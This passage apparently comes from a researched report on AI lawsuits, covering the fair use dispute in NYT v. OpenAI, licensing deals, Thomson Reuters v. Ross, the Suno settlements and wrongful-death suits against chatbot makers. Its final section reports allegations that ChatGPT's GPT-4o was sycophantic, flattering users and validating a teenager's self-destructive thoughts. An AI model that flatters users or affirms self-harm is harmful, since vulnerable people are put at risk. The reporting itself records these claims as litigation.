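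The statement does not bind Stein. A Times spokesperson replied that AI companies "simply need to pay fairly", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier déposé par le ministère* reported that twelve House Democrats later demanded to know why the department had not consulted the Copyright Office. On November 6, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

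The newest ruling came on December 4 from the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Stein. Two news sites, Raw Story and AlterNet, had sued OpenAI in February 2024, claiming only that it had removed author names and copyright notices. A trial judge dismissed the case because they had shown no actual harm, but the Second Circuit revived it by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that OpenAI's text-extraction programs had made new copies of the articles without permission, and that this injury was enough for standing even if nobody outside the company saw the copies, according to Infobae's *Un tribunal de apelaciones reactivó la demanda de dos medios contra OpenAI* (2026). The court did not decide whether the copying was fair use. TheWrap's *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* reported that the sites want at least $2,500 for each of thousands of violations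 and the removal of their articles from OpenAI's training data. More publishers may now try the same claim.

### The four fair use factors and a language model

**Purpose of the copying.** The Times writes articles for people to read. OpenAI argues in its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that it copied them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, so that a model could write new text. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarizes the publishers' brief, which answers that ChatGPT also tells people the news. The publishers rely on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, under which someone who copies for much the same purpose as the original needs a particular justification. They argue that OpenAI has none because the defendants' own experts admit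 that the models did not need news articles to learn general skills.

OpenAI has the stronger argument on training, since both judges in San Francisco found the training in their cases highly transformative. Its argument on retrieval is weaker, because when ChatGPT reads a newspaper's website to answer a question about this morning's news, the purpose looks much closer to the newspaper's own. In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considered the training probably fair, but not fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

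The fair use factor on the **nature of the work** probably helps OpenAI more than it helped Anthropic or Meta, whose cases involved novels and memoirs, because copyright protects the way a reporter writes a story but not the facts in it. OpenAI points out that the publishers' list of works includes sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. The publishers' best reply is that a review or an investigation contains far more original writing than a schedule, and that a model learning to write learns from the wording as well as the facts.

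**Amount copied.** OpenAI copied whole articles, which normally counts against a defendant. In 2015, however, the Second Circuit found that Google could scan entire books for a search tool that showed users only snippets. That court focused on how much text became available to the public, and its decision binds Stein. OpenAI therefore relies on the chat logs, in which its expert found 24 conversations out of 20 million where ChatGPT had repeated an article word for word. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to repeat articles. By OpenAI's count, they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works they tested, and on average under 4.4 percent of the text of each. The plaintiffs in the Google case lost even though they had extracted 16 percent of a book.

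These numbers make it hard to argue that people use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free. They are less useful for assessing retrieval, where a paraphrase of today's article may fully satisfy a reader without repeating a sentence. The publishers also argue that the law applies to the copies OpenAI made, whether or not users saw them.

**Effect on the market.** OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' websites. The Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its digital advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up by about a fifth. It published more than 95 percent of its articles in the case before OpenAI existed. The Times is the best-known plaintiff, but its success makes it a poor example of a publisher harmed by AI. A smaller outlet with falling traffic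 might have been more persuasive, but it probably could not have afforded the $28 million that the Times spent on lawyers.

Some of the publishers' evidence comes from the defendants themselves. According to Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in an email unsealed in September 2026 that publishers faced an "existential threat" from products that were "largely substitutive, period". Microsoft's records showed that users were 83 to 93 percent less likely to click through to the Times and Daily News sites from its Copilot chatbot than from its Bing search engine.

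One expert told Digiday that Turley's email probably eviscerates the fair use defense, which seems too strong. Turley was writing about a product, and under copyright law, it matters whether the product replaces the publishers' protected writing or only the facts they report. OpenAI can argue that Turley meant the facts. Also, the fall in clicks comes from a chatbot that searches the web, so it is weak evidence of whether training an earlier model on a 1975 article hurt anyone.

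The publishers' other argument is market dilution, which Judge Chhabria had proposed in *Kadrey*. This argument does not depend on how often the models repeat the publishers' text. They calculate that generating a million 500-word news-style articles at OpenAI's published prices would cost about $6,800. They also name a four-employee operation that runs 200 AI-generated publications.

IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that government lawyers call Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed". The law professor Matthew Sag notes that Chhabria's remarks were not necessary to the decision, since Meta won. Stein is free to adopt or ignore them. The Third Circuit has ruled against the developer of an AI legal research tool, in what its judges said was not a generative AI case. Copyright lawyers expect others to test how broadly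 the court's reasoning applies, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

How OpenAI obtained some of the articles could matter as much as the four factors, as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI got more than 1.8 million Times articles from a language research consortium whose license allowed only noncommercial use. OpenAI argues that publishers permitted retrieval by default until they changed robots.txt, a website file that lists which pages automated programs, or crawlers, may visit. Times employees discussed OpenAI's announcement of its crawler within days, but the newspaper took nearly a year to block it. The publishers answer that copyright law does not require owners to opt out.

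### What licensing deals pay, and what they prove

OpenAI has agreements with more than 20 news publishers, including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, The Atlantic, Condé Nast and News Corp. Few have disclosed their terms. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in 2024 that its parent's deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's products. In 2025 the Journal reported that Amazon would pay the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year on its journalism, so the Amazon deal covers a little over 1 percent of that. Amazon's annual payment is also slightly less than the Times had spent on suing AI companies.

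These deals are evidence on the fourth factor, because a court can count lost license fees as harm if a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. David Buttle, who runs a coalition of publishers seeking such licenses, told Digiday that the developers' conduct shows the content has a price. Chhabria had rejected a similar claim as circular. Publishers can now answer that objection better than they could in 2023, because they can point to real contracts.

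However, the contracts may cover more than training rights. A developer can also be buying access to paywalled or very recent articles, the right to display passages with links, or freedom from a lawsuit. Government lawyers note that publishers could still sell access to those articles if training were fair use. A contract that listed a separate price for training would be far better evidence than the total value of a deal.

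Even generous licenses for news would cost far less than computing power. If OpenAI paid 20 publishers as much as the Journal reported for News Corp, the total would be $1 billion a year. Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI about three times that every month for computing. But OpenAI also trains on a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Those pages have an enormous number of owners, and finding and paying all of them would be much harder than signing 20 publishers.

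The Times's suit has probably encouraged some of these deals, since each one removes a possible plaintiff. But it cannot explain them all, because OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer before the Times sued, and it also wanted current news for its products. The suit's clearest effect so far has been on how value is divided between OpenAI and publishers, though it is one of several causes. OpenAI has continued to train and release models throughout the case.

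### The delay argument

In May 2026 the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argued in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* that the slow pace of these cases is helping to determine their outcome. The main legal questions, he noted, were already obvious when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Copyright owners had filed 105 cases against AI companies by one count, but the cases were held up by disputes over jurisdiction, consolidation and discovery. By May the Times case had more than 1,300 docket entries and no ruling on fair use.

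The AI industry grew while the Times case was pending. Wilf-Townsend compares the capital spending on AI that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 to a national economy between Sweden's and Argentina's in size. In the first three months of 2026, lawyers in the case filed fewer than 200 docket entries, while Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled. Businesses and investors had by then made plans that assumed training is lawful, which lawyers call reliance.

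Finally, fair use is a flexible test, and a judge could write a respectable opinion either way. Wilf-Townsend expects few judges to use that freedom to wreck an industry that so much money depends on, and thinks the Supreme Court will avoid the question as long as it can. Judge Alsup's ruling against Anthropic seems to fit this prediction, because he faulted the company for piracy but not for training. Wilf-Townsend hopes courts will find training to be fair use, so his view of judges doesn't come from disliking the outcome he expects.

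The first step is the easiest to confirm, although the Times case is not unusually slow, since it will not reach the court's median time to trial until March 2027. Judges can move much faster, as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges. Alsup ruled on fair use ten months after the authors sued Anthropic. A decision by Stein would not end the Times case, because the Times and the Daily News want summary judgment only for articles that closely match text in the defendants' files, and would leave the others to a jury. At the Second Circuit's median pace, an appeal filed in January 2027 would be decided around May 2028.

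Courts can also act quickly before a final judgment. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on military uses of its models, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and defense contractors. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction less than three weeks later. Wilf-Townsend calls the label retaliatory and cites the injunction as an example of fast relief, without which the company would have suffered for as long as the case lasted.

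Fast relief was easier to justify in Anthropic's case than it would be in a copyright case. Anthropic challenged a single recent government decision, so the judge could restore the earlier situation without stopping anyone's research or taking a product from its users. The harm was also under way and hard to repair with money. The Times did not seek a preliminary injunction, but if it had, it would have had to show that damages could not compensate it even though it sells licenses. Under the *Winter* test, an AI company resisting interference therefore tends to get relief quickly, while its opponents tend to wait for trial.

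Asking for early relief does not guarantee a fast answer. Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024 and sought a temporary order against the use of its articles. The judge refused the order in July 2026, 20 months later.

It is harder to show that reliance changes how judges rule. Government lawyers told Stein that a ruling for the Times would hurt competition, science and national security, and those arguments carry more weight now than they would have in 2023. But the Second Circuit decided the Google case eight years before the Times sued, and Alsup and Chhabria both reasoned mainly from older precedents, so they might have reached the same conclusions about training in 2023. Chhabria even took the industry's expected earnings as a sign that it could afford to pay authors.

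Delay has also helped the publishers in some ways. A quick ruling would have come before most of the licensing deals and before anyone outside the companies had read Turley's email. *Kadrey* took less than two years, and the authors lost for lack of evidence. Long discovery is expensive, but it produced the evidence that gives the publishers a chance on the fourth factor.

Under *eBay*, a court can find infringement and refuse an injunction, so a judge can rule against OpenAI without shutting it down. That should make it easier to rule against a large industry, but even the minimum statutory damages for millions of articles would come to billions of dollars. Wilf-Townsend's argument is stronger against orders that would stop training than against a ruling that would only make developers pay.

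### What a loss would do to OpenAI

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggested that a win for the Times could "wreak havoc" on the industry's business models. Whether it would depends on the remedy and on what counts as one work. For statutory damages, copyright law treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, so a newspaper might collect only once for each daily issue. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that they can collect for each article. The table shows what that ruling would be worth to the Times alone, assuming it won on everything it has listed and counting one issue for every day from 1928 to 2024.

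| Counting method | $750 each | $30,000 each | $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,030,928 articles | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,400 daily issues | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

The larger totals would exceed anything OpenAI could pay, and a judge would probably reduce them. But a dispute about counting, which has received little public attention, could change the damages by a factor of about 170. At the minimum rate, OpenAI could owe roughly a year of Amazon's payments or three times what Anthropic paid the authors, depending on how the court counts.

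A loss would also push OpenAI to buy licenses, though it might not need many for news. If its models could have learned general skills without news articles, as the publishers argue, OpenAI could leave these plaintiffs' articles out of its next model without losing much ability. It would still want current reporting for retrieval. The greater danger is that owners of books, websites and computer code would rely on the same ruling. Wilf-Townsend doubts that companies could keep training models as they do now if all such copying required permission.

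The harshest remedy comes from section 503 of the Copyright Act (17 U.S.C. 503), which allows a court, as part of a final judgment, to order the destruction of infringing copies and the items used to reproduce them. The Times's original complaint asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work. A judge could readily order OpenAI to delete files of copied articles, as Anthropic agreed to do with its pirated books.

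An order to destroy a model is more doubtful. A court would have to decide whether the model's weights contain copies of the articles or are a means of reproducing them, and OpenAI would point out how little text the publishers' experts extracted. The section says a court "may" order destruction, so the judge could consider the model's users and choose a milder remedy, such as a better filter. The oldest models in the case, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, have long been obsolete, and destroying them would not slow OpenAI. To slow development, an order would have to cover current models or the training data for future ones.

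### Models trained on openly licensed text

If developers could train only on text they had permission to use, they could still build models, though probably not today's best ones. In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, government documents and old books. All of it was in the public domain or under licenses that let anyone reuse it. They then trained two models, both called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They trained one on 1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on 2 trillion.

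The smaller Comma model can be compared fairly with Meta's first Llama model of the same size, which was also trained on about 1 trillion tokens but without the restriction on licenses. Comma scored about 42 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, while Llama scored about 35. Comma was also better at writing code. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, Comma scored about 63 percent and Llama about 76. Openly licensed text contains a lot of science and software but few ordinary stories and conversations, which probably explains the pattern. The larger Comma model was similarly competitive with Llama 2.

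Those Llama models date from 2023 and were small even then. Alibaba's Qwen3, a model about the same size as Comma that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did much better on most of the tests. Openly licensed text is limited, so the larger Comma run had to repeat much of its data. The experiment shows that a useful model does not need unlicensed books and news. Nobody has published a comparable test at frontier size, so it is not known how well a frontier model would perform without that material.

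A rule that let owners opt out would leave developers far more text. In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. They removed websites that had blocked AI crawlers, even from older data, but kept copyrighted pages whose owners had not objected. Any ruling by Stein on OpenAI's robots.txt argument could therefore matter to other developers, although OpenAI makes the argument only about retrieval.

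### Courts in India, Germany and Britain

A ruling in New York will not settle the law elsewhere. In Delhi, ANI's request for a temporary order against OpenAI failed partly because most of the articles it offered as evidence were newer than the models' training data. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the judge provisionally found that training fell under an exception in Indian law for private use and research, as long as the copies came from lawful sources and not from behind paywalls without permission. The judge also held that Indian law could apply even though OpenAI trained its models abroad. OpenAI appealed that finding on November 21, 2026, and the court set a hearing for December 5, according to Mint's *Can Indian publishers sue OpenAI over ChatGPT training*.

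Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 about whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics that ChatGPT could repeat. The court ruled that the model contained reproductions of the lyrics. In London, the High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain.

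The Getty case suggests that a developer can avoid a country's rules on training by training the model abroad. If other courts follow the Munich court, training abroad will not be enough, because offering the finished model in a country could infringe copyright there. The developer would then have to remove the memorized text, buy a license or withdraw the model from that market.

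## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and the music generators: suits against smaller developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to release new models while copyright owners sue them. Some smaller companies have fared worse. Ross Intelligence, a start-up with an AI search engine for lawyers, announced its closure seven months after Thomson Reuters sued it. An appeals court ruled on the case more than five years after that announcement. The music generator Suno is still in business, but it has retired all the models it offered before September 2026 under a settlement with one record company.

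### A company that closed before the judgment

Ross grew out of a student project at the University of Toronto in 2014. It raised $4.3 million in 2015 and another $8.7 million two years later, according to LawNext's *Legal research company ROSS to shut down* (2020). Customers typed legal questions in ordinary English and got back passages from judicial opinions, which anyone may copy. Its main competitor was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and Thomson Reuters claims copyright in these summaries.

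Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020, alleging that Ross had taken Westlaw's content to build a rival product. That December the founders wrote in ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) that the suit had stopped them from raising more money and that they were running out of cash. They shut down the service on January 31, 2021, and let the staff go. Insurance paid for the defense, so Ross kept fighting the suit even though it no longer had a product.

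Ross's founders had an obvious interest in blaming Thomson Reuters, and a start-up that last raised money in 2017 may have been in trouble anyway. But Thomson Reuters's claim had not looked especially strong. At a hearing in November 2020, the judge then in charge asked whether the company was just speculating that Ross had used its material, LawNext reported. If the founders were right, an unproven claim deterred investors, who did not want to buy into years of uncertainty.

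### From headnote to training memorandum

Ross needed a large set of legal questions with good and bad answers to train its search engine. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memoranda from a contractor, LegalEase. The contractor's lawyers turned Westlaw headnotes into questions and paired each with four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. Ross converted the memoranda into numerical data and used it to train its software to match questions with passages. The finished product searched about 10 million opinions and never showed users the headnotes.

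The real memoranda are under seal, so Bibas (2025) made up an example in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. In his example, a headnote states that originality, for copyright purposes, means independent creation and some minimal creativity. The memorandum's question is whether originality means that, in nearly the same words. LegalEase had told its lawyers not to paste headnotes into their questions, but turning a statement into a question left most of the wording intact.

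Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, had left most of these issues to a jury in 2023, but he changed his mind while preparing for the trial. In February 2025 he ruled that headnotes are original enough for copyright, likening an editor who picks out the key words of an opinion to a sculptor who cuts away marble. He then compared 2,830 headnotes one by one with the questions and the opinions. He found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them, though he left a jury to decide whether some of those copyrights had expired. He also ruled that fair use did not excuse the copying.

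### The first appellate ruling on AI training

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit affirmed that decision. It was the first ruling by a US appeals court on whether training an AI system can be fair use.

Ross argued that it had used the headnotes only at an intermediate step, to build something new. The court answered that both companies used the headnotes for the same ultimate purpose, helping lawyers find relevant law, and that Ross hoped customers would drop Westlaw. It called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Courts have allowed software companies to copy a competitor's code while developing a new product, but in those cases copying was the only way to get at functional elements that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves. The judges wrote that "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," as quoted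 in National Law Review's *Westlaw Headnotes Meet AI Training*.

The two courts disagreed about whether the amount Ross copied favored fair use. Bibas had said it did, because the public never saw the headnotes. ROSS Intelligence (2025) also stressed that it had used 0.076 percent of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes. The Third Circuit treated each headnote as a separate work and found that Ross had copied each one whole without a good enough reason. Generative AI developers also copy whole works, so under this approach their defense would depend heavily on showing a transformative purpose.

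On market harm, the judges counted both the threat to Westlaw's subscriptions and the loss of a developing market for licenses to train AI. At oral argument, Ross had called the second kind of harm circular, according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Ross v. Reuters* (2026), much as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey v. Meta*. The court was not persuaded, even though Thomson Reuters had never licensed its headnotes to anyone else for training. It noted that Thomson Reuters trained its own AI products on them. This use shows that the headnotes are valuable as training data, but it is weaker evidence of a licensing market because it involved no sale to anyone else.

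The judges distinguished Ross from the chatbot cases. In a footnote, they considered the Justice Department's statement in the New York Times case and found that its concerns did not apply because Ross's system could not generate original expression. As National Law Review points out, this leaves open whether lost license fees count against a developer whose use is highly transformative. Copyright owners will still quote the passages on necessity and licensing. The news publishers suing OpenAI already argue that its models did not need their articles. OpenAI can reply that Ross had free access to the opinions that the headnotes summarized. It can also argue that a general-purpose model does not replace any one source, a defense predicted in The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

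The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on December 2, 2026 (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*). A trial on damages and the remaining issues comes next. If each of the 2,243 headnotes counts as one work, the ordinary minimum for statutory damages would be about $1.7 million. Even that may be hard to collect from Ross, which has sold nothing since January 2021.

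### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate songs from written descriptions. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both for copying recordings to train their models. They also complained that the generated songs compete with music made by people. Suno answered that its training was fair use. Its position is stronger than Ross's in one respect, because its models produce new expression, but weaker than OpenAI's in another, because a music generator makes the same kind of product it learned from and listeners can play one instead of the other.

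No US court has ruled on that defense. Udio settled with Universal and Warner in 2025, and Suno settled with Warner that November. The agreements changed the products in three ways.

After settling with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading their songs, apart from a brief window to save old ones. This keeps songs made on Udio from competing with the record companies' music on Spotify. Suno accepted milder terms with Warner, under which downloads would require a paid account and most subscribers would have a monthly limit. Suno's users can still release their songs elsewhere, and MusicRadar's *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music* reports that they can now distribute them through TuneCore, a service for independent musicians.

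Suno also had to replace its models, which it had trained on tens of millions of songs, including copyrighted recordings. On September 9, 2026, it launched a new family, v6, which it says it trained from scratch on licensed recordings and data from its users. According to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026), it is retiring all the earlier models, as the Warner settlement required. This is the clearest case so far of a copyright suit changing which models a company offers, although Suno agreed to the change and no US judge ordered it. Suno had ten months to prepare and was never without a product. The company calls v6 its best model yet. If so, the restriction on training data did not make its models worse, but Suno has an incentive to praise a product it is launching.

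The third change was payment. Suno's chief product officer told Engadget that its partnerships began earning money for the record companies on the day v6 launched (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Warner and BMG, another licensor, say they will pay artists and songwriters, but neither has disclosed how much. Musicians who distribute through Believe, TuneCore's owner, can choose whether Suno may train on their work. Vice's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* reports that Suno and Warner did not disclose whether Warner's artists could refuse. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). The lawsuits have therefore moved money from AI companies to record companies, but musicians' share of it is in dispute.

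### What the record companies are still fighting over

Universal and Sony have not settled with Suno. Talks stalled over license fees and reported demands for a stake in the company, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Major Labels Settle Suno Udio 2026*, which also lists Sony's suit against Udio as continuing. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment in UMG Recordings v. Suno pushed back* (2026) reported that by March 2026 the court had postponed summary judgment in the first Suno case to January 8, 2027.

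On September 18, 2026, Universal and Sony filed a second suit against Suno. They had found "millions" of their songs in Suno's training data, but the judge would not let them add those songs to the first case, according to Muyskens (2026), in *Universal, Sony Expand IP Battle With AI Music Startup*. In the new suit, they seek up to $9 billion over 60,202 recordings. They also allege that Suno found an indirect way to train v6 on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. Suno's use of user data may be relevant, because if that data includes songs people made with the old models, v6 could have learned indirectly from the recordings Suno was supposed to have given up. In October, Suno asked the judge to pause the second suit until the main rulings in the first.

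The $9 billion exceeds the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. At the ordinary minimum of $750 a recording, the same claim would come to $45 million, which Suno could pay from the more than $400 million it raised that month. Its survival may therefore depend less on whether it loses than on the damages awarded per recording.

Suno has already lost in Germany. GEMA, the royalty society that beat OpenAI in Munich, sued Suno there over six songs. On July 31, 2026, the court largely granted GEMA's request for an injunction and held that Suno owes damages. It found that Suno had infringed copyright through its training in the United States and through the songs it delivered in Germany, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The judgment is not final. Suno could filter out six songs, but GEMA represents many more.

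### Why Ross closed and Anthropic did not

The defendants differed in how much money they had, how many owners they depended on, and whether they could train on something else.

| | Ross | Suno | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $13 million raised by 2017 | Over $400 million raised in June 2026 | $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 |
| Owners of the disputed works | One direct competitor | Mainly three record companies | Thousands of authors and publishers |
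| Substitute data | Free opinions, with new questions written by lawyers | Licensed recordings and user data | Secondhand books |
| Result so far | Closed | Retired its old models, still in court | Paid $1.5 billion and kept its models |

Money explains a lot of this, but who owned the material also mattered. Thomson Reuters had already refused to sell Ross a license, and it had more to gain from Ross's absence than from any fee Ross could have paid. Record companies don't run music generators, so a licensed Suno can earn them money. No single author or newspaper can withhold enough text to stop a frontier developer.

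Bibas noted that Ross could have made its own questions or hired LegalEase to make them without infringing. With that substitute data, Ross could have complied with an adverse ruling and continued operating, if it had still had money when the ruling came. In court, however, the availability of a substitute counted against Ross because it showed that the copying was unnecessary.

### Do copyright suits favor large developers?

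EFF, a digital rights group that thinks AI training is usually fair use, argues that these cases will decide whether only wealthy companies can shape AI. Ross is the best example for that view. The New York Times has spent more than twice as much on its AI lawsuits as Ross ever raised from investors. A defendant's bills may be lower than a plaintiff's, but a start-up needs generous insurance or patient investors to defend itself for six years. Thomson Reuters later trained its own AI products on the headnotes.

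Suno is evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Mediasat's *Suno Unveils Music AI Models With Licensed Partners* (2026) reports that Bond Capital led Suno's June funding round while two of the three largest record companies were suing it. Evidently, a lawsuit does not deter every investor if the product is growing fast. Suno also obtained licenses despite being tiny compared with OpenAI. But few start-ups can raise $400 million, and the developer of a new music generator may now have to negotiate with record companies before it has any customers. Licensing could therefore protect Suno from later competitors.

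Ross's closure did not keep new companies out of legal research. Several of them filed a brief supporting Ross in the appeal, under the name Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025). They were evidently able to start and run their businesses while the case was pending, but their support for Ross suggests they thought the ruling could affect them.

Large developers are also more attractive targets for plaintiffs who want money. Anthropic has paid far more than any start-up could, and a plaintiff who wins against a bankrupt company may collect nothing. A small developer is most at risk when the plaintiff is a competitor, or when the developer needs a license from an owner who can refuse.

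Three companies are too few to show how these suits affect a whole industry, and nobody can count the start-ups that were never founded for fear of a suit. The effect is probably greatest in products such as legal search and music, which a small team can build with a few million dollars if the data is free. At the frontier, the cost of computing power had excluded nearly everyone before the first of these cases reached a judgment. Copyright suits may make it slightly harder to join the leading developers, but they are not the main reason there are so few.

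## Deaths linked to chatbots: Garcia, Raine and the product-safety suits

Since October 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides, psychological breakdowns and killings that they say the chatbots contributed to. Their suits are about how the finished product behaves, unlike copyright suits, which are about how developers obtained their data. By early December 2026, no jury had decided any of the families' cases. The companies changed their products while the cases were pending, mostly for teenagers, without a court order.

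### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app on which people chat with invented characters. Megan Garcia of Florida sued its maker, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to one of the characters and withdrawn from his family, and that the company lacked adequate safeguards for children. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which now employs both. Google said it had played no part in designing or managing Character.AI's model (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026).

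Garcia relied largely on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design or a missing warning. This law traditionally covers products, not services, so the defendants argued that a chatbot is a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed.

Lawyers have read Conway's ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, treats the question as open. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains the difference. Conway accepted the product claims about features of the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not those about the ideas the characters expressed. She was also ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and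 other courts do not have to follow her.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others from New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms, so the public does not know how much the families received or whether Google paid most of it. No court decided whether the app's design had caused a death.

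### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that the boy's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of it contributed, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

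More families sued that autumn, and in early 2026 the court brought 12 cases against OpenAI together so that one judge could handle their shared questions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of eight. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four, the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's criminal law against aiding suicide, because proving a breach of a safety statute makes negligence easier to establish.

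The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI designed its model GPT-4o to be sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users, and released it without enough safety testing. This goes further than Garcia's complaint about age checks, which a company can add without changing the model. A model's tendency to flatter comes from its training, and correcting it may require more training.

A former technology worker killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and the estates of both sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's argument that the son's estate should not have its own case in federal court while the mother's was pending in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In October, the legal nonprofit Tech Justice Law and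 its co-counsel filed four more suits, which the nonprofit expects to join the coordinated cases, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Nine states have sued over similar harms. None of the ChatGPT injury cases has gone to trial, and the coordinated cases have no publicly reported trial date.

Most of the families want money, but a few also want a judge to restrict a product. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose asked the court to pause the release of ChatGPT Health, a service that gives advice based on users' medical records, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice*. The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy want limits on children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of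 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Neither order would stop OpenAI from training models.

### Product changes beside the lawsuits

Garcia's suit was the first of its kind, so one can compare when the companies introduced safety measures with when the suits were filed and when other pressures arose.

| Date | Suits, laws and publicity | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and national newspapers cover the case | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and stricter filters for minors |
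| December 2024 | Texas families sue Character.AI | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| April 2025 | Users complain that GPT-4o flatters them | OpenAI withdraws an update to GPT-4o |
| Early August 2025 | – | OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5, then restores it for paying users |
| Late August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children; the Raines sue | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
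| September 2025 | Federal regulators open an inquiry; Garcia and Matt Raine testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age prediction and releases parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts chatbot laws; senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | California's laws take effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI begins to use age prediction |
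| February 2026 | A court coordinates 12 cases against OpenAI | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

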